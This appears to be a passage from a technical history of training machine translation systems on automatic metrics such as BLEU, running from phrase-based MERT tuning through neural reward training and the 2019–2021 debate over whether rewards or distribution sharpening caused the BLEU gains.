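$$\nabla_w J=\gamma\sum_{k}p_k\,(R_k-J)\,h(e_k)$$

The factor p_k(R_k − J) also appeared in the earlier example with three responses. With 200 candidates, a program can compute the whole sum. Starting in 2015, researchers training neural translation models estimated the sum from sampled translations.

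Smith and Eisner began with a flat distribution and gradually sharpened it, so that the search could pass over poor local optima before they appeared. They tuned their eight weights on 200 sentences for each of three languages and tested the systems on 2,000 others. The BLEU scores for translation into English were:

| Tuning method | Finnish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.02 | 5.31 | 7.43 |
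| MERT | 10.27 | 26.16 | 20.94 |
| Expected score, gradually sharpened | 16.43 | 27.31 | 21.30 |

The likelihood scores are so low that they may reflect a bad fit in this set-up more than likelihood training in general. The gains over MERT are statistically significant for all three languages, though small for German. Och had also tried smoothing and found that it gave almost identical results. Smith and Eisner's method did not always beat MERT on the tuning sentences, so they concluded that it generalised better rather than searched better. Part of the large Finnish gain may come from length, because the new weights favoured shorter output.

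They also tested which version of BLEU to average. Approximating the expected BLEU of the whole set did significantly better than summing sentence scores. The sentence-level substitutes for BLEU that policy-gradient training relies on can therefore give worse results.

Gradients also made it possible to train far more than a few weights. In *Maximum Expected BLEU Training of Phrase and Lexicon Translation Models*, He and Deng (2012) trained the translation probabilities, about 34 million numbers that earlier systems had computed from counts. They used 751,000 German–English sentence pairs from the European Parliament, with 100 candidates for each source sentence. To update the probability of a phrase pair, they took each candidate that used it, multiplied the candidate's probability by the difference between its BLEU and the average BLEU for that source sentence, and added up the results.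 That difference is the advantage again, although He and Deng derived the update from an algorithm used in speech recognition.

With so many parameters, they needed to stop the system from fitting the quirks of its training data. Their objective was

$$O(\theta)=\log U(\theta)-\tau\sum_{i,j}\theta^0_{ij}\log\frac{\theta^0_{ij}}{\theta_{ij}}$$

where U is the total expected BLEU, θ⁰ contains the original probabilities and θ the new ones. The second term is a KL penalty, which grows as the new probabilities move away from the old ones, and τ sets its strength. When He and Deng trained only the phrase probabilities, BLEU on a validation set rose by 0.74 points with the best τ but by only 0.21 with no penalty. They also rescaled the reference lengths so that the starting system's output had no brevity penalty. Training then had to improve the word matches instead of gaining points by changing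 the length.

On the test set, training all the probabilities raised BLEU from 26.22 to 27.33. In a second experiment, on Chinese translations of TED talks, BLEU rose from 14.68 to 15.92. He and Deng also found that the expected sentence score and the ordinary BLEU of the winning translations rose together during training. They did not ask people to judge the translations, so their results don't show whether the translations improved.

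### Which metric to tune to

MERT works with almost any metric, and by 2010 there were several. Word error rate (WER) is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. TER also counts moving a group of words as a single edit, and its extension TERp accepts synonyms and paraphrases. METEOR matches words, stems and synonyms, and its standard form puts much more weight on covering the reference than on avoiding extra words. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for rare, informative word sequences.

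Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008), in *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, tuned one Chinese–English system to several of these metrics in turn. On the 2005 test set, tuning to BLEU gave a BLEU of 35.9 and a WER of 63.1%, while tuning to WER gave 33.2 and 61.0%. Tuning to WER also shortened the average output from 31.8 words to 27.4. An empty translation has a WER of 100%, but a long, bad one can exceed that, so tuning to WER favours shorter output.

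Whether readers liked the results was a separate question. Earlier studies had found that TER, TERp and METEOR agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did, which suggested that tuning to them would produce better translations. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested this with a Chinese–English system of 14 features and an Arabic–English system of 16. They tuned each system with MERT to more than a dozen versions of the metrics, always from the same random starting points, and scored every result on the other metrics. Some of the Chinese–English scores were:

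| Tuned to | BLEU (higher is better) | TER (lower is better) | METEOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 | 76.75 | 43.29 |
| NIST | 31.67 | 75.20 | 43.11 |
| TER | 28.81 | 71.33 | 38.65 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 84.74 | 44.68 |

Each system did best on the type of metric it was tuned to, but those tuned to BLEU or NIST lost less on the other metrics. The exact version of a metric mattered less than its type. Tuning to a BLEU that counts sequences of up to three words gave a higher standard BLEU, 32.52, than tuning to standard BLEU. Cer and colleagues also repeated the tuning five times for some metrics. Standard BLEU scores varied more among systems tuned to TERp (standard deviation 2.53 points) than among those tuned to BLEU (0.29 points), so a single TERp-tuned system could be unusually good or bad by chance.

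The human test used the first 200 sentences of each test set. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw two translations and one reference, and chose the translation that was easier to read and better conveyed the meaning of the reference. Three people judged each pair, and a weighted majority vote decided the result.

For Chinese, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one on 57.5% of sentences (p = 0.02), and the NIST-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one on 55% (p = 0.089). For Arabic, they preferred NIST to TERp on 56% (p = 0.052), but BLEU and TERp were nearly tied. METEOR gave mixed results. A version fitted to human rankings beat TERp for Chinese on 60% of sentences. The clearest result was for Arabic, where that version lost to BLEU, 38% to 62%.

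Only three of the 25 comparisons that Cer and colleagues report are significant at the usual 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance alone. This is modest evidence for their conclusion that BLEU and NIST were the best general choices. There is stronger evidence against the rival assumption that tuning to a metric that agrees better with human judgements produces better translations. TERp agreed better, but people did not prefer the system tuned to it in either language. One reason may be that the systems couldn't use what made the newer metrics better. TER's allowance for moved words improved its agreement with people, but tuning to TER gave nearly the same scores as tuning to WER, and people saw no real difference between systems tuned to WER and to TERp.

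Later studies disagreed. Neubig and Watanabe cite a 2011 comparison that also favoured BLEU and two reports in which tuning to the newer metrics TESLA and MEANT gave better translations. They found few results in which replacing BLEU consistently improved human ratings.

A metric can be good for ranking systems but bad as a training target, though Och had expected better evaluation measures to lead directly to better translations. Researchers test how well a metric agrees with human judgments on translations that existing systems produce, while tuning searches for translations that score higher, including ones that score better than they should. BLEU without its brevity penalty could still rank systems sensibly if their outputs were similar in length, but as Cer and colleagues point out, a system tuned to it would probably learn to produce absurdly short translations.

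## Neural translation systems trained on BLEU, 2015–2018

By 2015, neural networks could match phrase-based systems at translation. A neural system replaces the phrase table and short list of features with a network. Its encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and its decoder uses these vectors to write the translation word by word. Most of these networks were recurrent, meaning that they carried a running summary of the text from each word to the next. MERT could not tune their millions of parameters, so developers trained them by likelihood, without the BLEU scores they had used to train phrase-based systems since 2003. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, called the absence of BLEU from training a major drawback.

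Several groups therefore returned to expected BLEU as the objective and estimated its gradient from sampled translations. The Transformer, a 2017 architecture that processes text without recurrence, translated better than their networks and replaced them.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from random parameters, where useful rewards are too rare. Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts with likelihood training and then hands each sentence over to REINFORCE a few words at a time, beginning at the end. For translation, the best schedule they found was:

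1. Train by likelihood for 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep likelihood training for all but the last three words of each sentence. The model writes those words itself, and REINFORCE updates them using the BLEU of the finished sentence.
3. Every five passes, let the model write three more words, until REINFORCE trains the whole sentence.

If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", the model in step 2 receives "the cat sat" and has to finish the sentence. Ranzato and colleagues describe perplexity as roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. For one of their datasets, likelihood training had already reduced it to about 50, compared with about 10,000 for a random model. The three missing words therefore have about 125,000 plausible combinations instead of a trillion, so the single ending that MIXER samples for each sentence has a much better chance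 of scoring well. MIXER's baseline is a linear function of the network's internal state, trained to predict the reward, so each word has its own baseline.

They tested MIXER on three tasks: translating TED talk subtitles from German to English, writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and captioning photographs. The reward for headlines was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the output. The comparison methods included the fix described earlier, which feeds the model some of its own words but keeps the reference as the target.

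| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 17.74 | 13.01 | 27.8 |
| Likelihood with some of the model's own words as input | 20.12 | 12.18 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 20.73 | 16.22 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on every task. In translation, it gained 3.0 points, but feeding the model its own words during training gained 2.4 without a reward. Much of MIXER's improvement there may therefore come from reducing exposure bias rather than from training on BLEU. In headline generation, the same method lowered the score, so MIXER's gain on that task is better evidence that the reward helped.

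These scores are for greedy output, in which the model always takes the most likely next word. Translation systems usually use beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial translations at once. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) read the beam-search scores off a graph in the MIXER paper as at most 20.3 for likelihood training and at most 21.9 for MIXER. MIXER's advantage is therefore about 1.6 points with beam search, compared with 3.0 for greedy output.

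They also tried REINFORCE on a model already trained by likelihood, without MIXER's stages, and reached 20.92 BLEU. That is slightly above MIXER's score, though their likelihood model, at 19.33, was also better than MIXER's. The model clearly had to be trained by likelihood first, but it may not have needed MIXER's gradual switch to REINFORCE.

Ranzato and colleagues also trained headline models on one metric and scored them on the other:

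| Trained on | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8.16 | 13.01 |
| BLEU | 9.32 | 15.1 |
| ROUGE-2 | 5.80 | 16.22 |

As with phrase-based systems tuned by MERT, each model did best on the metric it was trained on. Training on BLEU also raised ROUGE-2, but training on ROUGE-2 pushed BLEU below the likelihood model's score. A likely reason is that ROUGE-2 measures only how much of the reference the output covers, so extra words do not lower ROUGE-2, but they do reduce the precisions in BLEU.

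Closely related metrics can also conflict. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) trained models to write headlines using versions of ROUGE that measure precision as well as recall. Training on single-word overlap raised the single-word score from 36.53 to 36.96 but lowered the two-word score from 18.10 to 17.61.

### Minimum risk training

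One sampled translation gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Shen and colleagues instead sampled up to 100 translations per source sentence, removed duplicates and added the reference. They then treated this set S as if it contained every possible translation:

$$J_S=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,R(y),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The reward R is a smoothed sentence-level BLEU, and α controls how sharp the distribution Q is. The gradient is

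$$\nabla J_S=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(R(y)-J_S\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This method uses Smith and Eisner's 2006 formula, but it samples new translations instead of using a candidate list, and it trains a neural network instead of eight weights. The average reward of the sampled translations is the baseline, so the method doesn't need to learn one.

The value of α matters a great deal. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), which describes a system for a translation competition, keeps the original setting of 0.005. At that value, a translation that is a million times as probable as another gets a weight only 7% higher, so all the translations in the set count almost equally, including the reference, even if the model would almost never produce it. Because the reference has the highest reward, every update pushes the model towards it,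 which helps when good samples are rare. But J_S is no longer the model's expected reward, and researchers later proved that the method's gradient is a biased estimate of the true one.

Edunov and colleagues found that adding the reference to S could also make training unstable, so they left it out. The objective depends only on how probable the translations in S are relative to one another. A model can therefore satisfy it by making nearly all of them improbable, as long as the reference remains slightly more probable than the others. The model then samples poor translations.

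Shen and colleagues started from a model trained by likelihood. On English–French, their method raised BLEU from 29.88 to 31.3 with beam search, according to figures that Bahdanau and colleagues quote, which was a substantial gain over a strong baseline for the time. The method required generating and scoring many translations for every training sentence. Shen and colleagues found no significant improvement from using more than 100 samples, and the competition system used only 20.

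### A learned critic

Bahdanau and colleagues attacked the noise by training a second network, the critic, to predict the final score for every possible next word. The translation model, which they call the actor, then follows an estimate based on the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\hat Q(a;\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\nabla p_\theta(a\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and Q̂ is the critic's prediction. Suppose the model has generated "the cat" and then samples "is". REINFORCE would use the score of the finished sentence to adjust the probability of "is". If the critic predicts 0.9 for "sat" and 0.5 for "is", the actor-critic update can shift probability to "sat" straight away, even though the model didn't sample it.

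Predicting the score of an unfinished translation is difficult, but the critic can use the reference translation, which the translation model cannot. This is legitimate because the critic is used only during training. Bahdanau and colleagues trained it by dividing the sentence's score among its words. Each word's reward is the change in BLEU when the model adds that word to the partial translation. The critic's prediction for a word should equal this reward plus its average prediction for the next word.

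The estimate is less noisy than REINFORCE's, but any errors in the critic carry over to it. The critic sometimes predicted scores that were far too high for words that the model rarely samples, so Bahdanau and colleagues had to penalise large differences among its predictions. They also had to compute its training targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, without which training did not work. Before training the actor and critic together, they trained the actor by likelihood and the critic on the actor's output.

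On the TED data they compared the full method with REINFORCE, and with a hybrid that used the critic only as a baseline:

| Training | BLEU, greedy output | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 19.33 | 21.46 |
| REINFORCE | 20.92 | 21.35 |
| REINFORCE with the critic as baseline | 22.24 | 22.58 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 22.45 |

With beam search, ordinary REINFORCE was no better than likelihood training. The hybrid did best, which suggests that a better baseline helped more here than replacing the sampled rewards with predictions. The order was different on 12 million English–French sentence pairs. With some likelihood training mixed in, actor-critic raised BLEU with beam search from 30.71 to 31.13, while the hybrid reached only 30.37.

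Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the hybrid succeeded on the small dataset because it overfit less. Sampling adds variety to the training data, which reduces overfitting, and noisier estimates may reduce it further. Models trained on their own samples improved on validation sentences while improving more slowly, or even getting worse, on the training sentences. Some of the BLEU gained on small datasets could therefore be a side effect of sampling.

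Reduced overfitting can't explain the improvement in at least one case, a spelling task with so much text that no example was used twice. The model had to restore sentences in which random characters had replaced some of the originals. For 30-character strings with a 50% chance of corruption per character, actor-critic training cut the character error rate from 40.87% to 37.0%.

### The greedy output as baseline

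Self-critical sequence training, introduced in 2016 for image captioning, needs neither a critic nor a learned baseline. It subtracts the reward of the model's own greedy output:

$$\big(R(y)-R(y^{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the greedy output is "the cat is on the mat", with a smoothed BLEU of 0.49, and the model samples "the cat sat on the mat", which scores 1, the advantage is the difference, 0.51. A sample that scores below 0.49 becomes less likely. Training favours only samples that score higher than the greedy output, which is what the system would produce in use.

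This baseline is cruder when rewards are right-or-wrong. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the greedy response is A, which is wrong, so the baseline is 0 and does not reduce the variance. Using the average reward as the baseline would have cut the variance by two thirds. Once the greedy response is correct, the baseline is 1 and only wrong samples produce updates. The problem is milder with BLEU and the captioning metrics because they take many values between 0 and 1. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports that the method became the standard for captioning, but that a different baseline gives better results without extra computation.

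### Comparisons with the same network

Published scores from these years are a poor guide to which method is best, because the methods were tested on different networks. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018) gave this warning in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* when they collected results on the TED data, including 20.73 for MIXER and 28.53 for actor-critic. Their own network scored 28.06 with likelihood training alone, more than seven points above MIXER. Nine actor-critic runs on the same network scored between 28.95 and 29.16, so the reward added about one point, much less than the improvements in the network.

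Edunov and colleagues compared several objectives on a single convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together instead of one after another. Apart from the two likelihood baselines, each method generated 16 candidate translations per sentence and used BLEU to compare them. The scores are averages of five runs on the TED data:

| Objective | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 31.78 |
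| Likelihood with label smoothing | 32.23 |
| Score the best candidate above the model's favourite by a margin | 32.55 |
| Make the best candidate more probable than the others | 32.68 |
| Maximise the expected BLEU of the candidates | 32.84 |

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the reference word to the rest of the vocabulary, which keeps the model from becoming too certain. It does not use BLEU, but it produced 0.45 points of the total 1.06-point gain. The methods that used BLEU differed from one another by at most 0.3 points, so the choice of formula mattered less than ranking the model's own translations by BLEU.

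Several training details mattered about as much. With five candidate translations, training with label smoothing alone scored 32.21 BLEU, training on expected BLEU alone scored 32.45, and combining the two objectives scored 32.85. Starting from a model trained without label smoothing cut the gain from 0.64 to 0.33, possibly because that model already assigned too much probability to its top choices. Generating the candidates once, before training, made training 26 times faster but lowered the score from 32.85 to 32.44. Phrase-based tuning had the same problem, since a fixed list of candidates soon stops representing the system's output.

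The gains were larger for weaker models. Edunov and colleagues rebuilt an older recurrent network with a BLEU of 23.93 on the same translation task, and training on expected BLEU added 2.75 points. Beam search optimisation, a rival method that trains the model to keep the right translation in the beam, had added 2.33 points to an almost identical network, which made the comparison fair. On the much larger English–French dataset, training on expected BLEU improved one system from 40.58 to 40.95 and a stronger one from 41.02 to 41.22. These gains may have been smaller because likelihood training on millions of sentences had already fixed many of the errors that lower BLEU.

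*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) ran similar tests on the Transformer. Likelihood training gave a BLEU of 27.02 for English–German and 24.29 for Chinese–English. REINFORCE with sampled translations raised these scores to 27.22 and 24.70. With translations from beam search, the scores were only 27.06 and 24.42.

Edunov and colleagues had found the opposite, that candidates from beam search worked better than samples at every set size they tried. The difference may come from the objectives. REINFORCE estimates an average over the model's own distribution, which beam search does not sample from. Expected BLEU over a renormalised set is defined for any set of candidates, so beam search can supply good ones.

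A learned baseline raised the Transformer's English–German score only from 27.23 to 27.25. Wu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model concentrates its probability on a few similar translations, so one sample represents them adequately. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later gained nearly two points from a baseline when adapting a system to a new domain, where the model was perhaps less certain.

Both studies support continuing some likelihood training alongside the reward. On the Transformer, mixing the two raised the scores to 27.48 and 25.04. One reason to mix them, which Bahdanau and colleagues had already noticed, is that under actor-critic training alone the model could become so certain of each word that the gradient vanished. Likelihood training helped prevent that.

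Wu and colleagues found that adding data raised BLEU more than reward training did. They used models to translate 11 million Chinese and English sentences that had no human translation, and added the resulting pairs to the training data. Likelihood training on the enlarged dataset raised the Chinese–English score from 24.29 to 26.13, and reward training then raised it to 26.73.

### Google's reward and training objective

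None of these comparisons shows whether people preferred the translations. Google's researchers had asked people this in 2016, while building a neural replacement for the phrase-based system behind Google Translate. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a recurrent network with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers. The researchers trained it separately on 36 million English–French sentence pairs and 5 million English–German pairs.

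They replaced BLEU with a reward better suited to single sentences, which they called GLEU. It pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of two ratios, precision and recall:

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\;\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right)$$

For "the cat is on the mat" against "the cat sat on the mat", there are 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 9 matching n-grams of one to four words. Each sentence contains 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 n-grams, so the GLEU is 0.5. Unsmoothed BLEU is 0 because no four-word sequence matches. GLEU adds up the counts before dividing, so the lack of a four-word match lowers the score without making it 0. GLEU also needs no brevity penalty, because recall lowers the score of short outputs. All ten n-grams in the fragment "the cat sat on" match, but the reference has 18, so the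 score is only 0.56. Over a whole test set, Wu and colleagues found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU.

"Google's Neural Machine Translation System: Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation" (2016) samples 15 translations of each source sentence and subtracts their average reward from the reward of the translation being graded. If the average includes that translation, the baseline depends on the sample, and the proof in the earlier section no longer applies. This does little harm, because the expected gradient shrinks to 14/15 of its size but keeps its direction.

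Training began with likelihood alone until the model stopped improving. For English–French this took about six days on 96 graphics processors. A second stage of about three days then maximised a mixture of the two objectives:

$$O_{\text{mixed}}=0.017\,O_{\text{likelihood}}+O_{\text{reward}}$$

The likelihood term still matters at a weight of 0.017 because it is much larger than the GLEU term before weighting. An English–French model trained on likelihood had a loss of about 1.46 per token on the development set, or about 36 for a sentence of 25 tokens. Multiplying that by 0.017 gives about 0.6, which is comparable to a GLEU score between 0 and 1.

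The second stage raised English–French BLEU, averaged over eight models, from 38.95 to 39.92. English–German BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, even though it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set. The paper also gives the German baseline as 24.61, so the second stage probably made no difference to the test score.

Adjusting the beam search could provide about half of the French gain from reward training. Beam search tends to favour short translations, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole. Wu and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the search for length and for source words that the translation had not covered. On the French development set, the adjustments raised the likelihood model from 30.3 to 31.4 but the reward-trained model only from 32.0 to 32.2, so the advantage of reward training fell from 1.7 points to 0.8. Wu and colleagues explain that reward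 training had already taught the model to translate the whole sentence without omitting or adding too much.

### What readers thought

For the human test, Wu and colleagues used one ensemble of eight models trained by likelihood and another of eight models that had also gone through reward training. People fluent in both languages rated French translations of 500 English sentences, seeing four versions of each side by side. A score of 6 meant a perfect translation, and 4 meant one that kept most of the meaning but might contain grammar mistakes.

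| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

Reward training raised BLEU by 0.81 points, but the human rating fell by 0.02. Wu and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small. The BLEU gain, which had shrunk once they combined the models, may have been too small for people to notice. Finally, BLEU may not match translation quality as people perceive it.

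The first two explanations are plausible, but the other rows of the table give some reason to doubt that they are enough. Between the phrase-based system and the likelihood-trained network, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, or about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by about 0.14. The paper gives no error bars, but if the difference between two ratings of the same sentence had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error over 500 sentences would be about 0.045, and an increase of 0.14 would probably have shown up. This calculation is rough because a BLEU point gained from a better network may not change readers' ratings by the same amount as one gained by training on something close to BLEU, which is the possibility behind the third explanation.

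The result led Wu and colleagues to question whether reward training improved translations or only BLEU scores, and they did not use it in their experiments on Google's production data. Those experiments used single models trained to maximize likelihood on datasets 100 to 1,000 times larger. In human ratings, the new system closed 58% to 87% of the gap between the old phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

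## The dispute over whether the reward caused the gains, 2019–2021

Google's human ratings had cast doubt on whether a higher BLEU meant better translations. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked the more basic question of whether the reward had caused the rise in BLEU.

They trained a German–English Transformer by likelihood and then continued with REINFORCE on the same data. To reward a word, they let the model finish the sentence in several ways and averaged the BLEU of the results. This raised BLEU on news articles from 30.31 to 30.73. They then repeated the REINFORCE training with a reward of 1 for every word, and BLEU rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

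A constant reward does not depend on translation quality. If every translation gets a reward of 1, the model is trained only to imitate its own samples. The expected update is then zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

### Peakiness

Choshen and colleagues suspected that training had made the model's distribution more peaked, meaning that words that were already likely had gained probability. This can happen even if the expected update is zero. Take the earlier model with three responses, A, B and C, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Give every response a reward of 1 and use a learning rate of 0.5. One update then has these possible results:

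| Sampled response | Chance | New probability of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The changes to each logit average to zero. But the model usually samples A, which makes it more likely to sample A again. Over many updates, probability tends to concentrate on one response, usually the one that was most likely at the start.

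To test this on realistic distributions, Choshen and colleagues took the probabilities that a trained Transformer gave to its 30,715 possible next tokens and applied one update with a constant reward. Averaged across 10,000 trials, entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. In the translation system itself, training on BLEU lowered entropy from 3.45 to 2.82.

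It is less clear why a more peaked model should get a higher BLEU score. Sharpening alone can't affect greedy output, because the most likely word stays the most likely, but it can affect beam search, which compares whole sentences. Choshen and colleagues' evidence that sharpening raises BLEU is indirect. Earlier work on language models had found that sharpening the distribution produced gains similar to those from a form of reward training.

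### Promoting a better word

They also simulated how long REINFORCE would take to correct a wrong preference. The model chose a single token, starting from the Transformer's probabilities. The best token had a reward of 2, the others among the model's initial top ten had 1, and the rest had 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started second. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates, roughly the number in a real training run. The learning rate was about a thousand times higher than is usual in translation, and smaller rates produced no improvement.

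In the translation system, the reference word was already the model's first choice about two thirds of the time. In about half of the other cases it ranked fourth or lower, and the simulations suggest that training could do little for words ranked that low. After training on BLEU, more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, but there was little consistent change in the rest of the top ten.

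Mediocre tokens also earned a positive reward in the simulation, so they gained probability whenever the model sampled them, which made learning harder than necessary. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that REINFORCE learned faster in their simulations when the rewards were centred on zero, but in the translation system, centring the rewards stopped the model from learning. They took this as a sign that the gain came from the rewards being positive on average, not from the differences between them.

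In Machine Translation Weekly's *Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for NMT* (2020), Jindřich Libovický wrote that reward training for translation seemed to have largely died out after peaking around 2016. He had blamed the difficulty of scoring single sentences, but if Choshen and colleagues were right, even a good scoring method would not have helped much.

### The bias of minimum risk training

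Choshen and colleagues also proved that minimum risk training, which many translation researchers preferred to REINFORCE, does not maximise the expected reward. Their counterexample is a model with three possible outputs and one parameter θ, between 0 and 0.5:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\theta+\tfrac12\,(1-\theta-2\theta^2)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\theta-\theta^2$$

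which peaks at θ = 0.25. Minimum risk training instead follows the gradient of J_S, the average over a sampled set with rescaled probabilities. With two samples at a time and no smoothing (α = 1), the gradients at θ = 0.25 are:

| Sampled pair | Chance | Gradient of J_S | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.0625 | −0.889 | −0.0556 |
| a and c | 0.3125 | +0.735 | +0.2296 |
| b and c | 0.1563 | −0.778 | −0.1215 |
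| The same output twice | 0.4688 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | +0.0525 |

The average should be zero at the best value of θ, 0.25. It is positive there, so training continues past 0.25 and settles near 0.295. The rescaling causes the error because it ignores how changing θ affects the output missing from the pair.

The example proves that there is a bias but not that it matters much. At θ = 0.295 the expected reward is 0.5605, compared with 0.5625 at the peak. Choshen and colleagues point out that expressing θ through another parameter could move the two solutions arbitrarily far apart. That would not change the output probabilities, so the loss of reward would still be 0.002.

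Minimum risk training weights each sample by R − J_S, which is zero if the reward is constant, so a constant reward produces no update. The effect that raised BLEU to 30.72 therefore can't explain gains from minimum risk training. In the simulations, minimum risk training made the distribution only slightly more peaked, although it too struggled to promote a token that had started third or lower.

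### Familiar and new domains

Kiegeland and Kreutzer argued in a 2021 reply that Choshen and colleagues had left out standard parts of the method, such as a baseline, and had tested it where the model had little to learn. They used BLEU on German–English TED talks as the reward for two Transformers. One had already learned from the same talks through likelihood training, while the other had learned from 3.9 million sentence pairs from a different source. They also varied the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. Higher temperatures give more varied samples.

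These are the BLEU scores on TED talks with beam search. The last column is the rise in the average probability of the second model's most likely word, which measures peakiness.

| Training | Model that knew the talks | Model new to the talks | Rise in top probability, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 115% |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 | 89% |
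| With average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 | 95% |
| With baseline, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 | 104% |

No method gained much more than half a BLEU point on the model already trained on the talks. On the other model, gains reached 6.7 points, but the constant reward added nothing, even though it produced the most peaked distribution. It lowered the average probability of the reference word by 0.12, while policy gradient on BLEU raised it by about 0.10. At the learning rate used for the other methods, the constant reward made translations worse, so its reported score of 20.35, which shows no change, is presumably that of the starting model. With a learning rate ten times smaller, it gained only 0.09 points.

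Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that peakiness can't explain the gains in BLEU. The constant-reward result supports this conclusion, though among the runs with real rewards, the more peaked models generally scored higher. A model that is learning which translations are good should also become more certain, so learning normally produces some peakiness.

For the model already trained on the talks, minimum risk training raised BLEU with greedy decoding from 33.49 to 34.52, nearly twice the gain with beam search. Sharpening alone would have left the greedy translations unchanged, so training must have changed which words ranked first. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that a baseline and a higher temperature helped move reference words up from the lowest ranks.

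### What the two experiments can show

A BLEU reward R without a baseline can be written as (R − b) + b, where b is the average reward. The difference R − b reinforces the better translations, while the constant b reinforces whatever the model samples. On the new domain, training with b alone scored 20.35, with the full reward 22.62, and with R − b alone 24.53, so including the constant lowered the score by about two points. In Choshen and colleagues' earlier experiments, by contrast, the gain appeared with the constant alone and disappeared when they removed it.

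Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, help explain why the constant can do harm. They tested the problem Williams had described, in which an agent without a suitable baseline settles on the worse of two choices. This happened in 5% to 22% of runs, depending on the step size. They also compared pairs of baselines that produced equally noisy gradients, and found that the lower one made the agent commit early to whatever it had tried, while the higher one kept it exploring. A baseline therefore affects exploration as well as noise. The failures occurred with natural policy gradient, a variant that makes much larger updates for rare choices. For ordinary policy gradient they proved a more favourable result, so the constant may slow a translation model's learning without trapping it permanently.

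The constant should matter most when a model's samples are all about equally good, as may well be the case once the model has learned the reference translations. The expected gradient then nearly vanishes, and Razin and colleagues proved that this also happens with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. The estimated gradient is mostly noise, and without a baseline the noise grows with the average reward.

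Choshen and colleagues' control therefore shows that a gain of 0.4 BLEU is not evidence that a model has learned from its reward. It doesn't show that models can't learn from rewards, because their model had already trained on the references that determined the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain test shows that a model can learn a good deal from BLEU when the references are new to it. But their test provides little evidence on whether likelihood is the wrong objective, which was the original reason for training on BLEU. Likelihood training on the new references gave 29.38 BLEU, more than training on any reward did. The reward seems to have conveyed the content of the references less efficiently, and to be useful mainly where a system can get scores but not references.

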